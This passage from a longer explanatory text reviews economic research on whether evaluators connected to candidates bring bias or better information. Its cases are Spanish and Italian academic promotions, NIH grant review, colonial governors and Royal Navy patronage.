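Professors also teach, run courses and help colleagues, and people in the same department know most about this work. A committee member might accept a colleague with fewer publications because that colleague is an excellent teacher. Zinovyeva and Bagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole advantage. In a survey of 1,294 eligible evaluators, publications in journals indexed by the Web of Science database ranked as the most important factor in promotion.

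That answer doesn't fit every discipline. Law candidates had almost no publications in these journals, and having more did not improve their chances, but having a supervisor or co-author on the committee raised their chances by 21 points. Law committees may have been especially biased, or they may have relied on what they knew about candidates' books and teaching, which the database does not cover. The later-output score can't distinguish between these explanations.

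The score may also overstate the research of candidates with weak ties. It includes the number of theses a person examines, and professors often invite people they know to examine their students. If a committee member kept inviting an acquaintance after the contest, the acquaintance's score would rise without any improvement in their research. Repeating the comparison with only publications and citations would remove this problem.

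Promotion can change how much people publish, by giving them students and resources or by relieving them of the pressure to impress a committee. This distorts the comparison only if it affects connected winners differently from other winners. For example, a professor promoted with the help of colleagues might repay them by taking on more administration. That could explain lower output after the contest, but not the weaker records before it. An informed evaluator might have had good reason to accept those weaker records, but then we would expect the gap between connected and other winners to narrow after promotion. It narrowed for supervisors' students but not for colleagues.

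Rejected candidates' later output would provide another check. In the worked example, accepted strangers are better than rejected ones by 0.91 on average. For acquaintances, the gap is 1.21 if the evaluator has better information about them, but 0.85 if the evaluator only holds them to a lower standard. Promotion would widen the gap in both groups, but if it raised the output of everyone promoted by the same amount, the difference between the two groups' gaps would not change.

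### Estimates that need no later output

Bramoullé and Huremović applied their method, which uses only candidates' files and the committees' decisions, to the same contests. A file earns a grade φ, and a function Λ turns grades into probabilities:

chance without a tie = Λ(φ)

chance with a tie = Λ((φ + *B*)/σ)

*B* is the bonus from favouritism, and σ is above 1 if committees have extra information about connected candidates. For associate professorships, the estimates are about 0.50 for *B* and 1.19 for σ. A candidate with a 10% chance as a stranger would have a 14% chance with the extra information alone and 19% with favouritism as well. Someone with an 80% chance would drop to 76% with the information alone, because a candidate with an excellent file has more to lose when the committee knows them better, but favouritism would raise this to 83%.

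Overall, they attribute 37% of the advantage in associate professor contests to information and the rest to favours. In full professor contests they find only favours, perhaps because committees already knew the senior candidates' work. Their results by type of tie mostly agree with the evidence from later publications:

| Contest and tie | Gain from favours | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|
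| Associate professor, strong tie | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Associate professor, weak tie | 0.3 points (not significant) | 3.0 points (not significant) |
| Full professor, strong tie | 3.1 points | 1.0 point (not significant) |
| Full professor, weak tie | 1.6 points | −0.5 points (not significant) |

In the first row, supervisors, co-authors and colleagues seem to have both known more about junior candidates and favoured them, which the outcome test could not show.

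However, the method counts any extra unpredictability among connected candidates as information. If some supervisors fought hard for their students and others did not, the results would also look more random, and uneven favouritism would be counted as knowledge. The Spanish figures also depend on an assumed distribution for the unexplained part of the decision. Bramoullé and Huremović could relax this assumption for similar contests in Italy, and when they did, the small information effect they had first found there almost disappeared.

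### Who applies in Italy

*Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2019) studies the national qualification that Italy introduced in 2012, in which candidates knew their judges before deciding whether to compete. Researchers registered first, and a lottery then chose five judges in each of 184 fields. Candidates had about three months to withdraw. Those who went ahead and failed could not enter the next two rounds.

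Candidates withdrew 14% of the 69,020 registered applications. Having a supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee made candidates about 3 percentage points less likely to go ahead, but nearly 5 points more likely to qualify, for which the base rate was 34%. Among the third of candidates with the weakest publication records, such a tie made them 6 points less likely to go ahead, while among the third with the strongest it made no clear difference.

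A simplified version of their model shows how misleading such choices can be. Suppose that 30% of potential candidates are good, half of committees pass only good candidates, and the other half pass everyone. Good candidates always apply. Weak candidates with a friend on the committee find out whether it is lenient and apply only if it is, while those without a friend have to guess.

If the harm from failing is smaller than the benefit of qualifying, all the weak candidates without a connection apply. In each group, 65% of potential candidates qualify, but the success rate among applicants is 100% for those with a connection and 65% for those without. If the harm is larger than the benefit, weak candidates without a connection never apply. Everyone who qualifies without a connection is then good, compared with only 46% of those who qualify with one. An outcome test would suggest a lower bar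 for connected candidates, even though every committee treated both groups alike.

Self-selection can also look like better information. Committees make mistakes, so some weak applicants get through. If weak candidates with a friend on the committee stay away, the connected candidates who pass will be better on average than the unconnected ones, even if the judges didn't choose them more carefully.

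In Italy, looking only at candidates who went ahead with their applications would have overstated the advantage of a tie to an evaluator by 29%, even after controlling for publications and other characteristics. The Spanish results avoid this problem because candidates applied before the committees were drawn, but Bagues and colleagues point out that the Chinese academies' results may not.

The connected researchers who withdrew had apparently learned that they weren't ready yet. When the same committees sat again in the next round, a year later, these researchers were more likely than others to reapply and, if they did, to qualify. This is evidence against another possible reason for the withdrawals, that some candidates expected a connected judge to expose their faults.

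The judges' individual votes suggest that bias still played a part. Connected judges were 4 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate than unconnected judges of the same candidate. This held even among the candidates with the strongest publication records, whom unconnected judges supported 62% of the time. When most candidates pass, better information alone should tend to make a judge harsher. The true difference in opinion may have been larger, because the committees discussed each case and 86% of their decisions were unanimous.

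### Which judges to exclude

Drawing committees at random prevents candidates and universities from choosing the judges, but it does not remove favouritism, because some candidates will still benefit from having a friend on the committee by chance. Zinovyeva and Bagues recommend enforcing rules against strong conflicts of interest while keeping judges who know the candidates slightly. This is hardest in small disciplines, where supervisors and co-authors sat on committees more often and also helped candidates more, by 11 points compared with 6 in large disciplines. They therefore suggest defining disciplines broadly enough that other judges are available.

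The case for keeping weakly connected judges is strongest in contests for junior posts. In contests for full professorships, weak ties still raised candidates' chances, but neither the winners' later records nor Bramoullé and Huremović's estimates show that weakly connected judges made better choices.

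## Grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and concluded that reviewers know more about projects in their own area and are also biased about them. The outcome test of the Spanish contests used only the later records of successful candidates. Li also measured the quality of unsuccessful applications, so she could estimate bias and information from the same decisions.

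### Committees and ties

The NIH's main grant, the R01, averages $1.7 million over three to five years, and most academic biomedical labs in the United States depend on it. According to a 2013 draft by Li, standing committees called study sections judge most applications. Each covers a theme, such as cellular signalling, and meets three times a year to consider 40 to 80 applications. It has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and calls in 10 to 20 temporary reviewers as needed.

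Up to three reviewers, mostly permanent members of the review committee, read an application closely and score it. The committee drops the weakest third to half of applications without discussion. It debates the rest, and then every member votes anonymously. In the period Li studied, the NIH's institutes funded applications in order of their average score until the money ran out, and departed from that order less than 4% of the time. The last score to be funded is called the payline.

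Li counted an applicant and a reviewer as connected if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. They share a field but may never have met. The reviewer can still have a motive to help, since a grant brings money and attention to the field. In a guide for applicants that Li quotes, one reviewer imagines a neurotoxicologist on a committee thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A reviewer can also have a motive to oppose the applicant, because people in the same field compete.

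Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison of applicants whom reviewers had and had not cited could not separate the effect of a tie from the applicant's quality. Applicants can also usually get the committee they ask for, and they know who most of its permanent members are. Li therefore compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, 10,980 applicants had been cited by one permanent member and no other reviewer, and 7,049 had been cited by one temporary reviewer and no other reviewer. The two kinds of reviewer have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence.

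This comparison shows what an applicant gains when the reviewer who knows their work has more say. It leaves out any benefit from a tie to a temporary reviewer, so it probably understates the effect of being known. It also depends on permanent members not citing better scientists than temporary reviewers do. On Li's measure of quality, applications from the two groups of cited scientists averaged 11.4 and 10.3 citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was wider among the very best applications, where a few papers collect most of the citations.

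### A reviewer with something to gain

In Li's model, introduced in the first section, one reviewer advises a committee. If the committee rejects an application, the money goes to another use worth *U*, which is more than the average application is worth.

The reviewer recommends an application from another field if its expected quality is above *U*. They can judge applications in their own field more precisely, but they also gain the private benefit *B* when these are funded, so they recommend them if their expected quality is above *U* − *B*.

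In the model, the committee can't correct for this by discounting the reviewer's praise, because the reviewer loses nothing by exaggerating and nobody can verify the praise. A reviewer who wants an application funded will always say whatever is most likely to get it funded, so the committee learns only whether the reviewer is for or against it. The committee can only follow the advice or ignore it, and it follows the advice as long as the recommended applications are worth more than *U* on average.

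In the worked example from the first section, the committee tolerates more favouritism from a reviewer who is better informed about related applications. Let *U* be 0.5, with a noise variance of 1 for applications in the reviewer's field and 3 for others. The committee will follow the reviewer's advice on related applications until *B* reaches about 0.60. If the reviewer knew no more about these applications than about others, the committee would stop following the advice at about 0.35.

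The same example shows when the committee would do better to replace the reviewer with an impartial outsider. The last column gives the average gain per application submitted, compared with spending the money on the alternative.

| Adviser | Private benefit *B* | Bar | Gain per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial outsider | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Reviewer from the field | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer from the field | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
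| Reviewer from the field | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reviewer from the field | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

A small bias does almost no harm, because the extra applications it lets through are only slightly below the threshold. The outsider is the better choice only if *B* is above about 0.46, at which point the reviewer recommends almost half of all applications in the field. Whether to exclude connected evaluators therefore depends on how large their bias is and how much they know, so finding that they are biased isn't enough to decide.

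Bias and better information together help strong applications most. With a better-informed reviewer whose *B* is 0.21, an application with a quality of 2 has a 92% chance, up from 50% with an unconnected reviewer. The chance for an application with a quality of −1 rises only from 4% to 6%, because the reviewer sees its faults more clearly but is also biased in its favour.

### Judging applications that failed

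To test this, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often propose research they have nearly finished. Li told Kellogg Insight, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that such research tends to be advanced enough to publish even without the grant.

She therefore looked for papers that the applicant published within a year of the committee's meeting and that shared at least four meaningful words with the application's title. She measured the application's quality by the citations to those papers up to 2008. For example, her method matched a 1999 application titled "Genetics of Invasion and Egress in Toxoplasma" to a paper on how this parasite gets out of its host cell, and correctly left out a paper by the same scientist on a different parasite. But it missed two papers that acknowledged the grant.

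This strictness keeps out unrelated work but leaves many applications without citations. About 86% of the 93,558 applications have none on this measure. Some of these were poor, and others were good applications whose papers came out later or used different words. The measure can identify excellent applications but is much worse at distinguishing mediocre ones from bad ones.

Li checked whether the grants were raising this measure by comparing applications that scored just above and just below the payline, and found no difference in measured quality. She also repeated the analysis with papers published in the year before the meeting, which the grant could not have affected, and got nearly identical results.

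### What the tie was worth

About 21% of applications scored above the payline. Holding the total number of ties constant, an application's chance of doing so rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each additional permanent member with a tie to the applicant, depending on which other characteristics Li controlled for. This is a relative increase of 2–3%, far smaller than the effects of ties in Spain or at the Chinese academies.

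Committees also responded more to quality when the applicant had a tie to a permanent member. Among applicants whose only tie was to a temporary reviewer, an application one standard deviation better (51 more citations) had a 0.7-point higher chance of funding. With a tie to a permanent member, the increase was 1.6 points, more than twice as much. The 2013 draft had put the difference at just over 50%. Quality was also more closely linked to the decision to discuss an application when the tie was to a permanent member, though this result was less certain. The estimate for scores was too imprecise to show whether the same was true of them.

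These figures imply that an extra tie to a permanent member was worth as much as an improvement in quality of between a third of a standard deviation and a full standard deviation. The draft had put it at a quarter of a standard deviation. None of these estimates is very reliable, because a noisy measure of quality makes quality seem to matter less than it does, which makes the tie look large by comparison.

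Li also divided applications into quarters by how their measured quality compared with what the applicant's record and background would predict. The table gives the effect of one more tie on the chance of funding, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ties, quality from papers in the year before review | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
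| Permanent ties, quality from papers up to five years after | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| All ties, same applicant at different meetings | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

In the first two rows, only the strongest quarter clearly gained. The weakest applications should have lost if reviewers only had better information, and gained too if reviewers were only biased. No change is roughly what we would expect from a mixture of the two, as in the example where a weak application's chance goes from 4% to 6%, but we would also see it if the measure could not identify the weak applications. Among applications for new projects, the weakest quarter did lose about 0.8 points, which suggests that information matters more when there is no earlier grant to judge by, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

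Hidden merit is a less likely explanation for the pattern. If ties to permanent members only showed that an applicant was a distinguished scientist, they should affect funding in the same way as other signs of distinction, such as past citations. But citations raised the chance of funding by about the same amount in every quarter of applications, from weakest to strongest, whereas ties helped strong applications but not the weakest ones.

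The case for bias is weaker than the case for information. Li estimates from her regression that bias adds about 0.7 points, but better information alone could produce that estimate if errors are not distributed as her model assumes. In the worked example, where 21.4% of strangers clear the bar, reducing the noise variance from 3 to about 2.8 adds 0.7 points without any bias.

The last row of the table is better evidence of bias, because even the weakest applications gained there. It compares the same scientist at meetings where different numbers of reviewers had cited their work, which removes any lasting difference in talent but not changes over time. A scientist whose work is improving may be cited by more reviewers and write better applications in the same years. The comparison also gives weaker support to the idea that reviewers favour people they know because they know more about them,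 since the strongest quarter of applications gained no more than the middle quarters.

### If the ties had not counted

Li then estimated what the NIH would have funded if ties to permanent members had made no difference. She removed both effects of these ties from each applicant's predicted chance of funding, reranked the applications at each meeting, and selected the same number as before. About 2,500 applications changed places. The new set of grants had 3.1% fewer citations and 2.7% fewer publications, and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations fell from 590 to 572.

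Li writes in the abstract of the published article that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. In economics, "weakly" normally means that one thing is at least as large as another, so the two could be equal. The caution is justified because the loss of about 3% from ignoring ties depends on how much more closely decisions follow quality for connected applicants, and the estimate of that difference is only a little over twice its standard error. At the low end of the plausible range, reviewers have almost no extra information, and ignoring the ties would not have lowered the quality of the funded research. The result is decent evidence that ties did not lower the quality of what the NIH funded, and weaker evidence that they raised it.

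The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes the 3% as the loss from excluding closely linked researchers. Excluding them would be a bigger change than the one Li simulated, in which every reviewer stays on the committee and only the ties to permanent members stop mattering. A real ban would also remove these reviewers from discussions of other people's applications, or bring in replacements who might know the field less well. The loss might therefore be more than 3%, or it might be less if the remaining reviewers read the applications more carefully.

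Citations are also a questionable measure of quality here, because they come from the same community as the reviewers. Someone who cited an applicant before the meeting is likely to do so again afterwards. Comparing applicants with equal numbers of ties partly solves this problem. But if permanent members come from fields where researchers cite one another heavily, they could seem to be good judges of quality when they are only good at predicting what their own circle will like.

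It would help to measure the value of funded research by citations from outside academia, such as those in patents. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, report that more than 40% of NIH grants produce research later cited by a private-sector patent. If connected reviewers were also better at identifying applications that led to patents, mutual citation could not be the reason. This measure would not capture research whose value is not commercial, but that would affect connected and unconnected applicants equally unless their fields differ in how close they are to industry.

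Even an accurate figure for lost citations would leave out some of the harm bias causes. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Li pointed out that a student from a minority group or a rural university may decide not to enter a field that seems clubby. Such people never apply for grants, so they do not appear in her data.

The results also do not carry over easily to closer ties. A reviewer who has read and cited someone's papers knows a good deal about their work and usually owes them nothing. Spanish professors judging their own colleagues also knew them well, but the colleagues they helped to promote had weaker records than others who were promoted. The NIH results therefore support allowing reviewers from the applicant's field, but they provide little evidence on whether to allow the applicant's friends.

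27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a critique by an advocacy group, objects to changes the NIH has made to peer review since January 2025. It says the agency has closed an advisory council, moved all peer review into one centre and reduced the role of scientific expertise. If expertise does now play a smaller role, Li's estimates suggest that the NIH will choose somewhat worse projects, even if its reviewers become more impartial.

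### Reviewers who are harder on their own field

Some reviewers seem to hold work close to their own to a higher standard. In a grant competition at a research university, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals and measured the "intellectual distance" between each proposal and the evaluator's expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. This is strong evidence because, with random assignment, the proposals that experts read were no worse than those other people read.

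Stephen Gallo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary grant review, where reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise. According to The Scientist's *Tough Crowd*, they found that the harshest critiques often come from the people who know the field best. The study did not assign expertise at random, so reviewers who call themselves experts may just be more demanding.

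Better information can't easily explain harsher scores on average, just as it couldn't explain the generous average ratings at the call centre. One possible explanation is rivalry, which would be a negative *B* in Li's model. Another is that reviewers start from a high mark and take points off for each flaw they notice. Experts notice more flaws, so they would give lower scores. A committee that compares raw scores would then penalise applicants with expert reviewers, even if nobody intended it.

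At the NIH, applicants did better when the influential reviewers were the ones who had cited them. This result may differ from Boudreau and colleagues' because the ties were different. Someone who cites a paper has usually found it useful, whereas someone who works on the same topic may think the applicant's whole approach is wrong. NIH reviewers, unlike Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators, also discuss applications before they vote, so an expert who has listed many flaws can still tell the others that the project deserves the money.

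Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, had the scores of individual reviewers, which Li lacked. They analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, from 2012 to 2018. To measure expertise, they used language models to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's earlier publications. They then followed the funded projects for at least five years.

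Overall, reviewers' scores predicted project outcomes poorly. But scores from experts in the proposal's topic did predict publications, citations and attention outside academia, and these reviewers also had more influence on which proposals got funded. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were influential too, but their scores were no more predictive than other reviewers' scores. Committees were therefore right to listen to specialists, but they also seem to have mistaken prestige for knowledge.

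The specialists also made larger errors than other reviewers. They were accurate when they scored a proposal badly, but many of the proposals they liked best proved disappointing. A taste for novel, risky projects did not seem to explain this. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overrate the importance of their own area, look for confirmation of what they already believe, or deliberately promote weak proposals from their field, but the study did not test these explanations.

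Part of the error may come from how specialists use the scale. A reviewer who knows nothing about a topic and places every proposal in the middle of the ranking will be wrong by 25 percentile points on average. One who ranks proposals at random will be wrong by 33. Extreme scores therefore produce larger errors than middling ones unless they are based on good information, and specialists probably give more extreme scores. This doesn't explain why the errors were concentrated among the favourable scores, which looks more like favouritism or enthusiasm.

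These results do not contradict Boudreau and colleagues', because specialists can be harsher on average and still be too generous to their favourites. But they make it hard to design a simple rule. A funder that trusted specialists' criticism and discounted their praise would rely on their scores where Franzoni and colleagues found those scores most accurate. It would also let applicants' closest competitors block an application, while making it harder for them to rescue a good one.

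## Patronage in the British Empire, the Royal Navy and modern governments

Reviewers at the NIH had little power over scientists who already had their grants, but a minister who appoints a friend to public office usually stays in charge of that friend and can protect or promote them. Patronage is appointment to public office at a superior's discretion. Patrons may choose better or worse people than an impartial board would, and the people they choose may work more or less hard because of the tie. Two studies of British history reach opposite conclusions about patronage, partly because one mainly measures how officials behaved after appointment and the other measures how well patrons chose.

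### Colonial governors and their ministers

In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied the governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. The Secretary of State for the Colonies, a politician in London, appointed them for six-year terms. Governors controlled their colony's finances and in some places could make laws by proclamation. The Secretary of State learned what was happening in the colonies mainly from the governors' own reports.

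Xu's 2017 draft of *The Costs of Patronage* covers 456 governors in 70 colonies. It counts a governor and a minister as connected if they were blood relatives, were both hereditary aristocrats, had both gone to Eton, or had both studied at Oxford or Cambridge. To find relatives, Xu searched an online genealogy of the British elite for pairs no more than 16 steps apart. If each step is from parent to child, that includes seventh cousins. Only 10% of random pairs from the same genealogy were this close, so the measure identifies people from similar circles. But some connected pairs must have been strangers, as in the study of hometown ties in the Chinese academies.

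Elections and cabinet reshuffles replaced ministers about every three years on average. With each new minister, some governors gained a connection to the minister and others lost one, regardless of what the governors had done. Xu could therefore compare the same governor in connected and unconnected years, so that lasting differences in talent between governors did not affect the comparison. About a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection in this way.

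While patronage lasted, colonial governors earned about 10% more when they had a tie to the minister. The salary for each colony was fixed, so the increase came from transfers to better-paid colonies, which were larger and no further from London. Ministers might have been favouring people they knew or acting on better information about them. To tell which, we need to know how the governors performed.

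### Less revenue and more exemptions

London expected colonies to fund themselves, so raising revenue was a large part of a governor's job. To measure performance, Xu compared years when the same governor ran the same colony under different ministers. Only 15% of the 729 appointments included a change in the governor's tie to London, so the results come from roughly 110 of them.

Governors raised 4% less revenue in the years when they were connected to the minister, mainly because they collected less in customs duties. Xu read 405 years of colonial laws and found that connected governors were more likely to exempt goods from import duties. They also cut special spending on revenue collection by about 9% and on public works by about 11%. British newspapers were about 4 percentage points more likely to report unrest in colonies run by connected governors, and speakers in Parliament discussed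 those colonies more negatively. Connected governors were also less likely to receive the highest honours, even though the minister they were connected to made the recommendations.

Colonial taxes often fell on people who had no say in them, so lower revenue isn't necessarily a sign of bad government. Xu treats revenue as a measure of what London wanted from governors, not of the colony's welfare. Still, most of the population does not seem to have benefited from the lower taxes. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, says that the tax exemptions went to the settler elite.

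Another possibility is that ministers gave governors they trusted more freedom to set policy. A governor who granted an exemption with the minister's approval would not be slacking. But a minister would presumably trust the same kinds of people after losing control over governors' careers, so the end of patronage helps test this explanation.

### The reform of 1930

In 1930 the Colonial Office adopted the recommendations of a committee under the civil servant Warren Fisher, and an appointments board took over the selection of governors. The independent civil service commission nominated the board's members. Ministers still gave final approval but could no longer choose whomever they liked. After the reform, governors earned no more and raised no less revenue when they had a tie to the minister than when they had none.

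This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reform came at the start of the Great Depression, which reduced trade and customs revenue across the empire. Xu's method accounts for changes that affected all governors equally, but not for changes in what governors could do for their local friends. A governor who was desperate for money might have stopped granting exemptions regardless of who was minister. As with the fruit farm bonus, there was also no comparison group under the old rules. But the Depression does not easily explain why the pay advantage also disappeared, so the reform remains the more likely cause.

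### Conduct after appointment

Xu's model shows what the comparison measures. Governors choose their effort *e* by weighing how tiring it is against how much it helps their career, which leads to

*e* = θ × β × *V*.

Here θ is the governor's ability, β is how much they care about the future, and *V* is how much an extra unit of revenue improves their prospects of promotion. Suppose θ and β are both 1, and the governor serves under a minister who is a stranger and rewards revenue, so *V* is 0.5. The governor's effort is then 0.5. If a relative becomes minister and is likely to promote the governor regardless of revenue, *V* might fall to 0.3, and effort would fall with it even though the governor's ability is unchanged.

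The 4% fall in revenue is an effect of this kind. It measures how a person's conduct changes with protection, not whether the minister was a good judge of people. If the minister in the same example used private knowledge to appoint a relative of ability 2, this governor's effort would be 0.6 even with protection, more than an ordinary governor's effort without it. Patronage would then raise revenue, even though every protected governor would have worked harder under a minister who was a stranger.

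An official's performance can also improve when a friend is in charge. If ministers reward loyalty as well as revenue, or if success counts for more when a friend notices it, *V* rises and so does effort. But the colonial figures suggest that governors could win promotion through either ties or revenue, so those with a tie had less need to raise revenue.

Xu's draft also has evidence on how well ministers chose governors. Governors usually moved on after six years, so the candidates for a vacant colony depended on who happened to be finishing a term elsewhere. A colony was 21 percentage points more likely to get a connected governor if all the available candidates had a tie to the minister than if none did. Revenue later grew more slowly in colonies that fell vacant when many candidates had ties. Xu estimates that each extra year under a connected governor reduced growth over the whole appointment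 by 13 percentage points.

That is much more than the 4% effect of protection, which suggests that ministers also chose badly. But the 13-point estimate is not statistically significant, because the pool of candidates only weakly predicted who got the job. The estimate also combines the effects of choice and conduct. The conclusions in the published article's abstract are only about where ministers sent governors and how hard those governors then worked.

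The draft uses the same accidents of timing to test for lasting damage. Each year under a connected governor before 1930 appears to have lowered a territory's tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7% of its GDP, while connected governors after 1930 had no such effect. This is a very large effect for one year of somewhat lax government, even though exemptions can outlive the governor who granted them.

### Family ties in the Royal Navy

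Xu and Hans-Joachim Voth examined more directly how well patrons chose. In *Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019), they followed 5,848 British naval officers from 1690 to 1849 and the 3,904 ships they served on. The figures here come from the January 2020 revision.

The most important step in an officer's career was promotion to post-captain, which qualified him to command a larger warship. The Admiralty, the board that ran the navy from London, made or confirmed these promotions at its discretion. Once promoted, officers rose strictly by seniority. Family connections helped from the start of a career. Horatio Nelson first went to sea on his uncle's ship, passed his lieutenant's examination before a board that his uncle chaired, and became a post-captain at 21.

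Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if he was a blood relative of the First Lord of the Admiralty or the Admiral of the Fleet, using the same genealogy and 16-step limit as the study of governors. They treated officers missing from the genealogy as unconnected. 562 officers were connected at some point. To measure performance, they added up the enemy ships an officer captured or sank and the battles he took part in. Counting battles makes this partly a measure of opportunity, but the main results hold when battles are left out. If captures are left out, the advantage of connected officers becomes small and statistically insignificant.

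The promotion decisions come close to a test of accuracy. Each additional success raised an unconnected officer's chance of promotion in a given year by about 9 percentage points, and a connected officer's by about 15. Losing a ship reduced an unconnected officer's chance by 6 points and a connected officer's by 13. If the Admiralty had simply favoured relatives, we would expect it to forgive their failures more readily. Gaining a relative at the top made almost no difference for an officer with no successes.

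### Captains after promotion

Officers promoted by a relative had about the same battle records before promotion as other future captains, but they did considerably better afterwards. In the table, a "success" is a capture, a sinking or a battle fought.

| Measure | Difference for captains promoted by a relative | Average for all officers in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year, within five years of promotion | +0.13 | 0.18 |
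| Successes a year, whole career | +0.08 | 0.15 |
| Successes a year, if the patron left office within five years | +0.09 | 0.15 |
| Captured a ship in a fleet battle | +8 points | 14% |
| Lost own ship in a fleet battle | −1.5 points | 2% |
| Won a duel between two ships | +23 points | 66% |
| Lost a duel | −1 point (not significant) | 10% |
| Fought an inconclusive duel | −22 points | 24% |

Unlike the result for governors, this advantage does not depend on the patron staying in office. A relative who has left the Admiralty can no longer hand out ships or protect anyone. Voth and Xu also adjusted for whether the captain had a relative in office at the time.

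Connected captains had more opportunities, as they were 10 percentage points more likely to have a ship in a given year after promotion. Among captains with a ship, those promoted by a relative had built up about 1.1 more successes than others, but the gap fell to 0.7 when Voth and Xu compared captains who had commanded the same ships. Better ships may therefore explain about a third of the original gap.

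The battles are more informative because the captains faced similar conditions. In fleet battles, connected captains did better than others in the same part of the line. The duels were mostly chance encounters at sea, which no patron could have arranged. Connected captains had bigger ships in the duels, averaging 36 guns against 29, but adjusting for the two ships' relative firepower hardly changed the difference in victories.

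Connected captains won more duels because they rarely let a fight end without a result. Voth and Xu call this "fighting spirit". It is a good example of soft information, because a lieutenant's examination cannot show whether someone will chase a damaged enemy, but an uncle may know. Having powerful relatives could also make a captain bolder, since he may have had less fear of the automatic court martial that followed the loss of a ship.

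Officers with relatives at the top might also have been better for reasons unrelated to the patron's judgement. Voth and Xu found in *Legacy on Deck* that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even after their patron had died. Boys from naval families may have learned more about ships and fighting before they joined.

To deal with this, the patronage study compares connected officers with one another. Some became post-captains while their relative was in charge of the Admiralty. Others had a relative who passed them over, and were promoted only later, under an Admiralty to which they had no tie. In the five years after promotion, the first group had about 0.1 more successes a year. Both groups came from well-connected families, so an advantage common to all such families cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that patrons could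 tell which of their relatives would make good captains. Over whole careers, however, the gap was much smaller, at 0.02 successes a year.

### Good and bad Admiralties

These averages cover 49 pairings of First Lord and Admiral of the Fleet, and some were much fairer than others. Admiral Anson, First Lord during the Seven Years' War, said he promoted lieutenants whose ships had fought well, whether or not they had friends to recommend them, but the second Earl Spencer had a reputation for favouritism.

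For each pairing, Voth and Xu estimated how much a good battle record helped an officer's promotion, and how much a family tie helped officers with equal records. Under an Admiralty with average favouritism, captains promoted by a relative accumulated about 1.5 more successes than others. An increase of one standard deviation in favouritism reduced this advantage by 0.6. On these figures, the advantage would have disappeared only if favouritism was about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Few Admiralties showed that much favouritism, so although it reduced the benefits of patronage under many of them, it rarely cancelled those benefits.

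War also changed how the Admiralty treated relatives. In peacetime, a success at sea raised a relative's chance of promotion no more than anyone else's. In wartime, it raised a relative's chance by an additional 7 or 8 percentage points. Admirals presumably knew their nephews as well in peace as in war, so they may have had useful knowledge all along but acted on it only when they badly needed good captains. The able men in Kolkata similarly used what they knew about their friends only when money was at stake. Voth and Xu point out that admirals may also have had better information in wartime.

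The connected officers' later advantage comes entirely from captains promoted in wartime. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because officers promoted in peacetime had fewer opportunities to fight, and when hardly any captains are capturing ships, good and bad ones have similar records.

### Why the navy's results differ from the colonies'

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate who was appointed from how they behaved in the job. The Colonial Office might have chosen some excellent relatives who then worked less hard when they had a friend in London, and the navy might have chosen good captains who would have fought even harder without protection.

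Naval officers do seem to have responded to protection in this way. In 1757 the navy executed Admiral John Byng for failing to recapture Menorca from the French. According to *Encouraging Others*, a study of this case and 963 courts martial, Byng's relatives fought markedly better after his death. Captains related to other convicted officers also improved, but those who still had other important connections improved little. This last difference suggests that the captains improved because they had lost a protector, rather than because they feared sharing Byng's fate.

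In the patronage study, however, officers had about 0.04 more successes a year while a relative headed the navy, even after allowing for who had promoted them. Voth and Xu think loyalty or concern for reputation may have made these officers try harder. A relative in office could also get them better ships or send them to waters with more enemy vessels to capture, which would raise their number of successes without extra effort.

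The navy's career structure may also have limited the harm from patronage. A post-captain's next promotion depended on seniority, so a relative could get him a ship but could not move him up the seniority list. Governors, however, depended on the minister for their next colony, so a tie to the minister could still help them advance without raising more revenue.

Bad results were also easier to see at sea. Captains kept detailed logs, lieutenants kept their own, and everybody knew when the navy had lost a ship. The Colonial Office received revenue figures every year, but these rose and fell with trade and harvests, so a minister in London would have struggled to notice that a governor was raising 4% less than they could have.

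A disappointing governor also did the minister little harm, whereas an admiral who promoted a timid relative might lose a battle and, in wartime, endanger the country. In a column for VoxEU, Voth and Xu argue that patronage worked in the navy because its leaders valued merit and rival fleets punished poor performance. The length of patrons' time in office is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 49 pairings at the top of the navy lasted a little over three years on average, about as long as a colonial minister served.

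No one has directly tested any of these explanations, because the two organisations differed in so many ways. Applying each study's method to the other organisation's records would help. Researchers could compare governors appointed by a connected minister with other governors, using only the years after that minister left office. If the governors chosen by friends did better in those years, ministers had chosen well and the harm came from the protection they gave.

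### When offices keep patronage

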